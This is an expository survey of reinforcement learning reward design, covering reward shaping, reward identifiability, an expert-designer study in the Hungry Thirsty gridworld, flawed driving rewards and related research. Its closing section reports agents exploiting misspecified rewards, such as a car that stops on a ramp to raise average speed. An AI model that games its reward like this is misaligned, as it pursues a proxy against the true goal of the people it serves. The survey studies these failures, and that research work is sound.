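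*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. However, it tolerated changes in the size of the reward terms much better, which made it easier to tune. The theorem gives a reason to expect this tolerance, since multiplying a potential by ten gives another potential.

### Rewards that agree in one environment and differ in another

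Designers often have only evidence about the correct reward, such as demonstrations by an expert or the good behavior of an agent trained on their reward in a test environment. Skalse and colleagues studied how precisely different kinds of evidence can identify a reward, even with unlimited data.

Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 for A and 2 for B, and another gives 10 for A and −8 for B. The action is worth 1 on average under both, so an agent that maximises expected return treats it the same way. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to A, it is worth 0 under the first reward function and 10 under the second. If another action always gives 5, the agent should now avoid the original action under the first function and take it under the second, but an observer could not have distinguished the two functions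 by watching the agent's earlier behaviour.

The numbers 10 and −8 are not special. Any reward that pays $x$ for A and $2 - x$ for B averages 1 at even odds. If A has probability $p$, the average becomes

$$2(1-p) + x(2p-1)$$

Unless $p$ is exactly one half, a suitable choice of $x$ gives this any value at all.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same is true in general. For any reward, any training dynamics, any new dynamics, and any target values for the actions in each state, there is a second reward that gives every action the same expected reward as the first under the training dynamics and matches the target values wherever the dynamics have changed. In the proof, the second reward has to satisfy two linear equations for each affected action, one for the old probabilities and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are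 never multiples of each other.

The result applies to any method that learns a reward from the expected returns of actions, or from anything that follows from those returns. This includes learning from demonstrations, because a policy follows from the returns of the available actions. The result doesn't apply to comparisons of short clips. If one clip ends in A and the other in B, a person's choice between them depends on the rewards for A and B separately. Skalse and colleagues show that, in an idealised model where people answer with a known pattern of random error, unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every transition that can occur in training.

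Behaviour in a second training environment would also help distinguish the two rewards in the example. If A has probability 0.9 there, the action has an expected value of 0.2 under one reward and 8.2 under the other, so an agent's choice between it and an action worth 5 under both would show which reward the agent was following.

Neither kind of evidence covers transitions that can't happen in training. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments have very different reachable states, a learned reward in the new states depends mostly on how the learning algorithm extrapolates. A larger environment usually has many new states.

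### Simple rewards escape only part of the problem

The theorem relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the current state, or on the state and the action, it cannot be shifted between outcomes, and Skalse and colleagues show that this particular ambiguity disappears. Many handwritten rewards have this simpler form, including all those in Hungry Thirsty.

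They can still fail to transfer, as P23's reward did when the food was far from the water. The theorem covers only rewards that agree on the expected reward of every action, whereas P23's reward and the task metric agree only on which policy is best in the easy layout. Two rewards can share an optimal policy under one set of dynamics but not under another, and a designer who checks a reward by watching a trained agent sees only the policy.

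Even potential-based shaping can lose its guarantee if a designer simplifies it. Suppose $\Phi$ rises by 1 with each square to the right along a corridor. Ignoring discounting, $F$ gives 1 for each step to the right and subtracts 1 for each step to the left. In an empty corridor, the designer can get the same result by giving 1 whenever the agent chooses "right" and subtracting 1 whenever it chooses "left". Skalse and colleagues observe that a rewriting like this is always possible in a deterministic environment. But the two rewards are only sure to match under the dynamics the designer had in mind. If someone builds a wall across the corridor, an agent that keeps walking right into it gets nothing from $F$, because its position doesn't change, but gets 1 every time from the simplified version.

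### How much a small change can cost

In the two-outcome example, a small change in probability makes the two rewards' averages differ greatly only if the rewards can be very large. If the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the averages are 0.8 and 2.8. For the same change to produce a difference of 1,000, the second reward would have to give 5,000 for A and −4,998 for B. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the size of a reward, but most designers do limit it, at least implicitly.

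With such a limit, a short calculation bounds the damage. Let $\delta$ be the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes of an action. Subtract one reward from the other, and let $W$ be the largest spread of this difference across the outcomes of any one action. If the two rewards agree on the expected reward of every action in training, then in the new environment they disagree by at most $W\delta$ per step. Over a whole run, the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward loses at most

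$$\frac{2W\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

of the return it could have had under the right one. In the example, the difference is 10 for A and −10 for B, so $W = 20$, $\delta = 0.1$, and the per-step limit is 2, which is exactly the gap between 0.8 and 2.8.

For rewards between 0 and 1, $W$ is at most 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the greatest possible return is 100 and the loss is at most $400\delta$. If the shift is one percentage point, the loss is at most 4. Once the shift reaches 25 points, the bound is no longer informative, because it is at least 100 and the loss can't exceed the greatest possible return.

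This kind of bound is useful for a robot that trains in simulation and then works on a slightly more slippery floor, but it doesn't help with a new layout. When the food in Hungry Thirsty moves to another corner, most of the grid behaves as before, but eating in the old corner no longer feeds the agent, so $\delta$ for that action is 1, its maximum.

### Misreading the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour, which requires a model of how preferences lead to behaviour. The standard models mostly assume that people choose optimally apart from some random error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the earlier analysis to cases where the model is wrong, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before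 the inferred reward becomes faulty.

A wrong model of behaviour is a separate source of error from ambiguity. If someone puts off a long walk to the food out of impatience, an algorithm that assumes perfect planning would infer that they value being near the water. More demonstrations of the same kind would only strengthen that mistaken inference. Skalse and Abate think it unrealistic to remove such errors completely, except possibly in very narrow domains. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved.

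### Capable agents and limited information

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to write down for a reward to be safe in an environment the designer doesn't yet know. In their model, an outcome is a whole course of events, and the designer's true preferences give each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

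They judge the result against two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. An agent that knows the environment and maximises an arbitrary reward is far worse, because it may rearrange the world in ways nobody wanted. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between these two levels. To reach the threshold, the proxy reward $\hat{r}$ has to carry at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

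$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, in bits. On the right, $p$ is found by taking the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaging it over possible environments, and choosing the outcome with the highest average. $q$ is the expected value of maximising the best arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. The last factor, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ differs from one that lands heads with probability $q$, and it grows as $q$ approaches zero.

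The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the environment will allow. The proxy therefore has to include enough good outcomes, as fallbacks, that at least one is likely to be attainable. If each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million, the proxy needs about a million of them. In a larger environment, where any particular course of events is less likely to be attainable, the designer has to supply more outcomes.

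Whether the total is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $q = 0.001$, the divergence is about 4 bits. Multiplied by a million, that makes half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, their divergence reflects the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare, and the theorem neither assumes this nor can establish it.

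The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that grouping hardly helps if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is not the case in Hungry Thirsty, where any particular run of 200 steps is possible in only some layouts, but every layout allows some run in which the agent eats often. The four numbers $[0, 0, 1, 1]$ are therefore enough for every layout. The case for catastrophe is stronger where nobody can name a simple property that good outcomes share.

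The agent's ability matters as much as the designer's information. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can beat the harmless baseline if the agent optimises it weakly enough. Their proof shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

Finally, the designer in this model cannot revise the reward. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch a particular failure after finding it, and they expect continual updating to reduce the need to get the reward right at the start. Designers who work by trial and error do revise their rewards, but only in response to failures they see. If they test only in an easy environment, the reward is effectively fixed in advance for harder ones.

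## How expert designers' rewards fared on easy and hard layouts

Designers may miss a fault that appears only in harder layouts, even after a lot of trial and error. Booth and colleagues asked thirty people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, then tested each reward in two layouts. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners.

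### How practitioners write rewards

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US universities. All of them had designed a reward function in the past year, most often for a robotics task, and 22 had used trial and error. Fifteen had started from a reward that someone else had written and may have tuned in a different environment.

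Most respondents judged a reward function by what it led an agent to do. Eighteen watched the agent after training, and fifteen plotted a performance metric during training. Only two scored example trajectories, although this is the one method on the list that needs no trained agent. A designer can calculate the total reward for "stay at the water for 200 steps" and "walk to the food and eat" on a large grid, and find out in a few minutes that the wrong trajectory gets more reward.

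After seeing an agent's performance level off too low, thirteen respondents had changed the reward and eleven had changed the algorithm or its settings (they could give both answers). An invalid reward and a learning failure can both cause such a plateau, so some of these changes may have addressed the wrong problem. Seven respondents had closed a loophole in the reward after seeing an agent exploit it.

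### Published rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) reviews the published rewards in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. It examines ten of the papers closely, mostly with help from their authors. The review proposes eight checks for faults in a reward, seven of which work without a trained agent. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

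| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping with no guarantee of safety? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; of the 8 examined closely, none discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank a worse drive above a better one? | 7 of 9 did |
| Does it accept too much risk? | 9 of 9 did |
| Can a trained agent exploit a loophole? | One known case |
| Does it leave out outcomes that matter? | No count |
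| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | All 8 authors who described their process had |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | 9 of 10 did |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave more to the car that crashed.

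Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a simple version of the mistake. If each stretch of road adds 1 to the reward and a crash subtracts 1, a car that covers four stretches and then crashes gets 3, while a parked car gets 0. Raising the crash penalty to 10 only postpones the problem, because a car that crashes after 5 stretches gets −5 but one that crashes after 50 gets 40. The penalty is fixed and the reward for progress grows with distance, so a designer who tests only on short routes may never notice it.

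One of the seven rewards came with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress along the route and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage, so a car that crashes after 500 metres gets about 500 points and a parked car gets none. Another paper's reward subtracts 50 points for either crashing or running out of time, so at the end of the episode a car that stayed parked does no better than one that crashed.

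A reward can fail this check and still be valid. Under the CARLA reward, a car that can reach a destination a kilometre away earns about 1,000 points by arriving safely, which is more than it would earn by crashing halfway. The wrong ranking matters when the car can't be sure of arriving and must choose between a risky drive and not driving, as human drivers do in severe weather.

For the third check, Knox and colleagues calculated how many kilometres a car must average per crash for driving to earn more reward than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving when the car crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

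One of the two rewards that passed the second check shows how a harder setting can change the risk a reward accepts. It was for crossing a road junction, and it gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Where the car has a clear view, an episode lasts at most 20 seconds, so a car that never sets off loses 1 point. Where something blocks the view, the limit is 60 seconds and waiting costs 3 points. Ignoring the few steps that the crossing itself takes, driving is worth more than waiting as long as the chance of a crash is below

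$$\frac{1 + 1}{11} \approx 18\% \quad\text{with a clear view, and}\quad \frac{1 + 3}{11} \approx 36\% \quad\text{with a blocked one.}$$

This calculation is not in the review, but it uses the rewards and time limits listed there. Under this reward, twice the risk is acceptable at the junction where the car's view is more limited, only because waiting loses more reward under the longer time limit. The calculation leaves out discounting, which Knox and colleagues consider the correct approach for judging tasks that end. With the algorithm's discount factor of 0.99, the thresholds are closer, at about 15 and 18 per cent.

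Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An agent crashes constantly early in training, and if the penalty for each crash is large, it may get a higher reward by not driving and so never learn how. But a penalty small enough to avoid this is too small once the agent drives well. Knox and colleagues accept that large penalties can cause this problem, but reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

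Knox and colleagues had to judge what counted as shaping, and when a paper didn't state the length of its routes, they estimated it or assumed one kilometre. One of the nine rewards they reviewed was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. These limits are unlikely to account for all of a 2,000-fold gap, but they make its exact size less important than its rough scale.

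Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in these papers, such as a car driving in circles to collect reward. They suggest that designers had already removed such loopholes through trial and error. They report one subtler case, in which a racing agent always tried to stay in the middle of the track, as its reward explicitly encouraged, and so did not take the best line. They also suspect that designers usually train agents for longer after settling on a reward than while tuning it, which would give the final agent time to find faults that the test runs were too short to reveal.

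### Thirty designers, an hour each

The driving review offered no chance to observe the designers at work, and driving has no agreed task metric for testing the finished rewards. Hungry Thirsty has such a metric and is small enough for value iteration.

Booth and colleagues recruited participants from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were research master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. To count as an expert, a participant had to have done research on or with reinforcement learning, or to have passed a course that covered it in depth.

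Each session lasted an hour and paid $40. Participants worked in a notebook (a document that runs code), where they chose the reward's four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. They talked aloud as they worked, while the experimenter took notes and sometimes asked what they were trying to do. They had to train at least three agents, but could train the same one three times. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. The researchers would then train a new agent with each submission, and the designers of the ten agents that ate the most would get another $10.

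To avoid pushing people towards trial and error, Booth and colleagues randomised whether the prompt for the reward or the algorithm came first in the notebook, as they explain in an appendix. During training, the notebook plotted the number of fed steps in each episode, the return from the participant's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. From these plots, participants could easily have recognised an agent that earned plenty of reward at the water while eating almost nothing.

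The food can be in any of four corners and the water in any of the other three, which gives twelve layouts. The two are in adjacent corners in eight layouts and in opposite corners in the other four. Booth and colleagues checked each submission by value iteration, so the results don't depend on whether an agent happened to learn well.

### Results on the two grids

The first twelve participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid. They struggled, so the researchers gave the remaining eighteen a 4 × 4 grid.

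| Grid | Valid in adjacent corners | Valid in opposite corners | Longest distance from water to food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 16 steps |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 (83%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 9 steps |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | |

The calculation for P23's reward suggests that a reward that works at a long distance should also work at a shorter one. If that holds for all thirty, eleven people wrote a reward that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones, and nobody did the reverse. If the layout made no difference, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. (An appendix counts six rewards as invalid even in easy layouts, where the main text implies five, which would change eleven to ten.)

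The difference between the grids is less certain. Fewer rewards still worked in the opposite-corner layout on the larger grid, as expected if distance is the cause. But with so few participants, a difference of this size would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The researchers also didn't assign people to the grids at random, and everyone who used the larger grid took part before those who used the smaller one.

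### Why the designers missed it

The notebook picked a layout at random each time a participant trained an agent, and kept it for that agent's whole lifetime. Only four of the twelve layouts put the food and water in opposite corners, so a participant who trained one agent with a given reward had a two-in-three chance of never testing that reward on such a layout. With three agents, the chance was still about 30 per cent.

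Few participants could have tested each reward many times. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. In the researchers' own experiments, training one agent with a neural network took 3 to 11 minutes, so 55 minutes would fit about 5 to 18 full runs if participants spent all of it on training.

Even a run in a hard layout might not have revealed a fault in the reward, because the agent has farther to walk there and would have eaten less under a perfect reward too. Participants could also change the algorithm, the settings and the reward all at once, which made it hard to tell what had caused a bad result. Someone who saw the agent do well twice and badly once could reasonably have blamed the algorithm.

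The instructions and the bonus may have added to the problem. The task description said the corners were random, but it didn't ask for a reward that works in every layout. The bonus went to the agents that ate most, so participants had more reason to aim for a high score than to guard against an unlucky placement. Booth and colleagues still treat working in every layout as part of the assignment. That seems fair as a test of whether the reward encodes the task, but less fair as a test of how carefully people would have worked if they had known what the test would be.

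### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Participants could also have found the fault by reasoning, without seeing a hard layout. To learn how they reasoned, Booth and colleagues summarised all 990 statements in the session transcripts and grouped the summaries into themes. Most participants (83 per cent) made statements showing that they chose reward values by ranking how good each state is. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent is in each state.

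P25 was one of the designers who ranked the states. Being fed and not thirsty was best, so it got 1, and being both hungry and thirsty got −1. P25 thought being free of thirst was better than being fed, so being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and being fed but thirsty got −0.35. In the usual order, the reward is $[-1.0, 0.3, -0.35, 1.0]$. Its optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. By the formula from the worked example, this reward stops working when the food is 5 steps away.

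Ranking the states can still lead to a reward that works, but the designer also has to choose how much better each state should be than the next, because these gaps decide whether a trip to the food is worthwhile. The reward $[-1.0, -0.9, -0.95, 1.0]$ puts the four states in exactly P25's order, and by the same formula it works up to 28 steps.

Some participants did think about the walk. P5 noticed that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large "because the agent knows it will be penalized on the way back" to the water. P5 was describing the second term of the formula. P23 also thought about how rewards add up, but still submitted a reward that failed in opposite corners. So it isn't enough for designers to know that rewards accumulate; they also have to calculate the total.

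Booth and colleagues conclude that the rewards were invalid mainly because people didn't pay attention to accumulated reward. The explanation is plausible and fits earlier work by Knox and Stone, who found that non-experts were similarly short-sighted when they trained agents by giving feedback. But the percentages alone don't establish it. Only 16 of the 30 rewards were invalid, so at least nine of the 25 people who ranked states must have submitted a reward that was valid everywhere. A stronger test would compare the share of valid rewards among people who mentioned accumulation with the share among those who didn't, but the paper doesn't report this.

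### Unneeded shaping and discarded rewards

All but one of the thirty participants shaped their reward, although any of the available algorithms could have learned from the sparse reward, $[0, 0, 1, 1]$. They couldn't have known this in advance, and with an hour to produce a working agent, they had reason to help it learn. But trying the sparse reward would have taken only one run, and that reward is valid in every layout.

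Many participants also tried a better reward than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms instead of the participants' own. They counted a participant as having overfit if, with at least one of the algorithms, any earlier reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. Of the 22 people who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 met this definition.

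This definition of overfitting is loose, because someone who tried four rewards has three discarded ones, and each can beat the submitted reward under any of the three algorithms. In the appendix, Booth and colleagues give a stricter version that averages over the algorithms before comparing rewards. By that measure, 11 of the 24 experts submitted a reward that was clearly worse on average than one they had already tried. That is half of the 22 who had tried more than one reward.

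The most striking case is P20, who tried $[-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 1]$ and then submitted $[-5, 15, 5, 100]$. The agents were trained with DDQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Those trained on the first reward were fed for about 28 steps per episode, while those trained on the second were fed for about 0.2.

These two rewards are nearly the same apart from their scale. Dividing the second by 100 gives $[-0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1]$, which has the same bonus for not being thirsty as the first. By the formula, the first works up to 16 steps and the second up to 15, so both should be valid everywhere on a 4 × 4 grid. The collapse therefore looks like a learning failure. Multiplying a reward by 100 can make a neural network's updates far too large if the other settings stay the same. P25's comment illustrates how people choose the scale: "I've heard that reward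 scaling is pretty important."

### How far the results carry

The 47 per cent of participants who wrote a reward that worked in the opposite-corners layout is a rough figure, because there were only thirty participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 30 to 64 per cent, and it assumes a random sample of reward designers, which this was not. Twenty-nine of the thirty were students, and a professional with weeks to spend would probably test more layouts than anyone could in an hour.

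On the other hand, real projects are harder in ways that matter more. Participants knew all the rules, had a precise task metric on the screen and had only four numbers to choose. There were twelve layouts, few enough to list on paper. A designer working on a robot or a car usually has none of these advantages, and Booth and colleagues note that specifying the task metric is often difficult in itself. The driving rewards also suggest that more time and experience don't remove the problem, since the researchers who wrote them had whole projects in which to notice that crashing earned more reward than staying parked.

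The exact failure rate is probably a poor guide to other tasks, because it depends on how far apart the food and water can be and how rarely the hard layouts come up. The reason for the failures seems more general. People chose a reward by watching a few runs, mostly in easy layouts, and they couldn't tell from those layouts how large the bonus could be before it caused failures in the hard ones.

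Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with more experienced designers or in a different environment. A useful repeat would tell participants that their reward must work in every layout, and let half of them choose which layout to train in. If that half's rewards held up much better, the failures would be due mainly to the random draw of layouts, and otherwise to how people think about reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, designers instead write a separate reward for each environment, so they don't have to start with one that suits them all.

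## Simulations that change the learner instead of the environment

A designer who moves a task to a harder environment usually also trains the agent for longer, and often changes the algorithm or uses a larger neural network. Several research groups have kept the environment fixed and changed only the learner, to see how much can go wrong from changes to the learner alone.

### Ranking the same rewards twice

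Besides studying human designers, Booth and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in Hungry Thirsty. They built reward functions by giving each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1, removed some that obviously favour staying at the water, and kept 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents were fed throughout training. Then they changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, and ranked the rewards again.

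They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. For every possible pair of rewards, check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. (The version in the study, $\tau_b$, also corrects for ties.) A value of 0.12 means that two rankings agree on 56 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

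| What changed | Rewards compared | $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| Algorithm, DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| Algorithm, PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| Algorithm, A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
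| Algorithm, PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |

PPO, A2C and DDQN train neural networks, which takes much longer, so Booth and colleagues compared the algorithms on only 107 rewards. Participants in the designer study had tried all of these rewards, and all were valid in the easy layouts. With so few rewards, chance could easily produce a value within about 0.13 of zero, so only the 0.25 clearly stands out. PPO and A2C are also closely related, since both adjust the policy directly, but the rankings from DDQN and Q-learning have nothing in common even though those two algorithms are related as well.

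Changing the learning rate gives the cleanest comparison because it can't affect which policy is optimal. Changing the discount factor also changes the distance over which a given bonus works, so some rewards probably moved in the ranking because they had become invalid.

Correlations this low are still surprising. Many of the 5,196 rewards would keep an agent at distant water forever, and these should score badly at any learning rate, which should make the rankings more similar. Noise probably explains part of the result. Ten agents per reward is a small sample when the food and water are in random corners, and if many rewards score nearly alike, small chance differences will change their order. Ranking a second batch of agents trained with identical settings would show how large this effect is, but the published table has no such comparison.

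### Two rewards that depended on the learner

The largest differences do hold up. Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times on the reward $[-1, -1, -1, 0.1]$, whose values are for being hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. The agents were fed for about 47 steps per episode at $\gamma = 0.8$ and about 6 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

By the formula from the worked example, this reward favours eating at every distance, because a hungry agent gets the same −1 whether or not it is thirsty. The poor result at 0.99 therefore looks like a learning failure, and the arithmetic of Q-learning suggests a cause. An agent that loses 1 on nearly every step has a return close to $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is −100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only −5 at $\gamma = 0.8$. If its estimates start near zero, they get about two thirds of the way there after roughly

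$$\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

updates, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 2,000 updates at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.8$. A 6 × 6 grid has 864 combinations of state and action, and 2,000 episodes contain 400,000 steps, so each combination gets fewer than 500 updates on average. Until the estimates settle, the negative rewards keep pushing the agent to explore.

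Changing the algorithm produced an even larger gap. Over 5,000 episodes, DDQN agents trained on $[-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]$ were fed for 232,055 steps on average, or 46 per episode. A2C agents trained on the same reward were fed for 107 steps in total, about one every 47 episodes. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because its two scores were so far apart, so one would expect a smaller gap in new runs. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, estimated from the midpoints of the ranges in the paper. The difference fell from about two-thousandfold to about ninefold.

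The reward itself is also flawed. By its formula, the bonus works only up to 12 steps, but the food can be 16 steps from the water on the 6 × 6 grid that these agents used. This should make agents trained with either algorithm miss some meals in the hardest layout, but it can't explain why the first A2C agents hardly ate in any layout.

The sparse reward, $[0, 0, 1, 1]$, was the best of the 107 for both PPO and A2C. Every other pair of algorithms had different best rewards. A bonus that speeds up one algorithm may therefore hinder another, and a comparison of two algorithms is unfair if someone tuned the reward with only one of them. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

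### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Singh and colleagues had already proposed choosing a reward to suit the agent, in what later work calls the optimal reward problem. Given an agent $A$, a set of candidate rewards and a distribution $P$ of environments, the problem is to find the reward that makes this agent do best on the task metric $M$:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim A(r),\,E}\,[M(\tau)]$$

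Here $A(r)$ is the agent learning from reward $r$, and $\tau$ is everything that happens over its lifetime in environment $E$. If the candidates include the sparse reward that corresponds to the metric, the best reward can't do worse than that one. It can do better if the agent can't find the best policy unaided, perhaps because its lifetime is short or its memory is poor. The best reward depends on both $A$ and $P$, so it may be different for another agent or another set of environments.

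Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this on an agent that looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent sees a worm only when it is on the same square, and it can't remember which corridors it has just found empty. It can plan as far ahead as it needs to, but the learned model it plans with has the same limits.

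| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Limited agent, rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Agent that acts at random | 6.0 |
| Limited agent, best reward found | 74.5 |
| Agent that keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

When the agent was rewarded only for eating, it ate about once in 116,000 steps, far less often than an agent that acted at random. The rewarded agent's model predicted food where there was none, so the agent got stuck and didn't search elsewhere.

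Sorg and colleagues added a reward for variety, $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately gives 0, and repeating it after 50 steps gives 0.98. The best weights they found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for variety. The resulting reward made the agent tour the corridors, and it found a worm about every 13 steps.

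A designer who ranked outcomes by importance would probably not have chosen those weights. They suit an agent that forgets where it has been. An agent with a good memory might earn more reward by touring the whole grid than by going straight to the next worm, so the same weights could hurt performance once the agent's memory is fixed.

A second version of the experiment let the agent see the worm from anywhere but limited how many steps ahead it could plan, and varied that limit. With no planning, extra reward made no difference. At intermediate depths it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. At depths of 8 or more it no longer helped, because the agent could plan all the way to a worm from any square. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never benefits from a reward that differs from the task metric.

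A reward of this kind can also work in a new environment if the agent's weakness matters in the same way there. One world in the paper has a dark room where the agent can't tell two squares apart, and another has a fan that blows it away from the food. The agent's model fails in both places, and in both worlds the best reward penalised going where the model predicts badly. In the windy world, an agent with the reward tuned for the dark room did 97 per cent as well as one with the reward tuned for the windy world, and more than twice as well as one rewarded only for eating. Sorg and colleagues describe this as a small and preliminary illustration.

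More recent work by Devidze includes a method in which an expert keeps adjusting the reward to the learner's current policy, so no single reward has to suit the agent at every stage. However, the expert must already know the optimal policy.

### Stronger agents trained on a wrong reward

In these experiments, the reward may have been sound, but the learner was often too weak for it or badly matched to it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the opposite case by writing nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulated environments. They trained agents of different strengths on these rewards and measured the task metric, which they call the true reward. They first varied strength by changing the size of the neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

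| Environment | Fault in the designed reward | Did the true reward fall with larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, sharply |
| Road traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, sharply |
| Road traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, sharply |
| Pandemic policy | Too little weight on health | No |
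| Pandemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes, sharply |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, with no sharp drop |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls a car that has to join a highway from a ramp, and the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. As an invented example, suppose that all twenty cars, including this one, travel at 20 metres per second if it merges. If it stops instead, the other nineteen can travel at 22, which raises the average to 20.9. But the stopped car's passengers never arrive, so the average commuting time rises.

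Pan and colleagues couldn't compute the optimal policy in environments this large. But the stopped car earned more designed reward than the merging car and less true reward, so the designed reward ranks the two behaviours in the wrong order. The small networks did well only because they hadn't found the behaviour with the higher designed reward. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues on weak optimisation allows for this.

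The researchers also strengthened agents in ways other than size:

- Longer training, in Riverraid with too little weight on smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell, although larger networks had done no harm with this reward.
- Finer control of acceleration, in traffic. The designed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
- More testing for infection, in the pandemic simulation, which gave the agent better information. The true reward fell slightly, again with little change in the designed reward.

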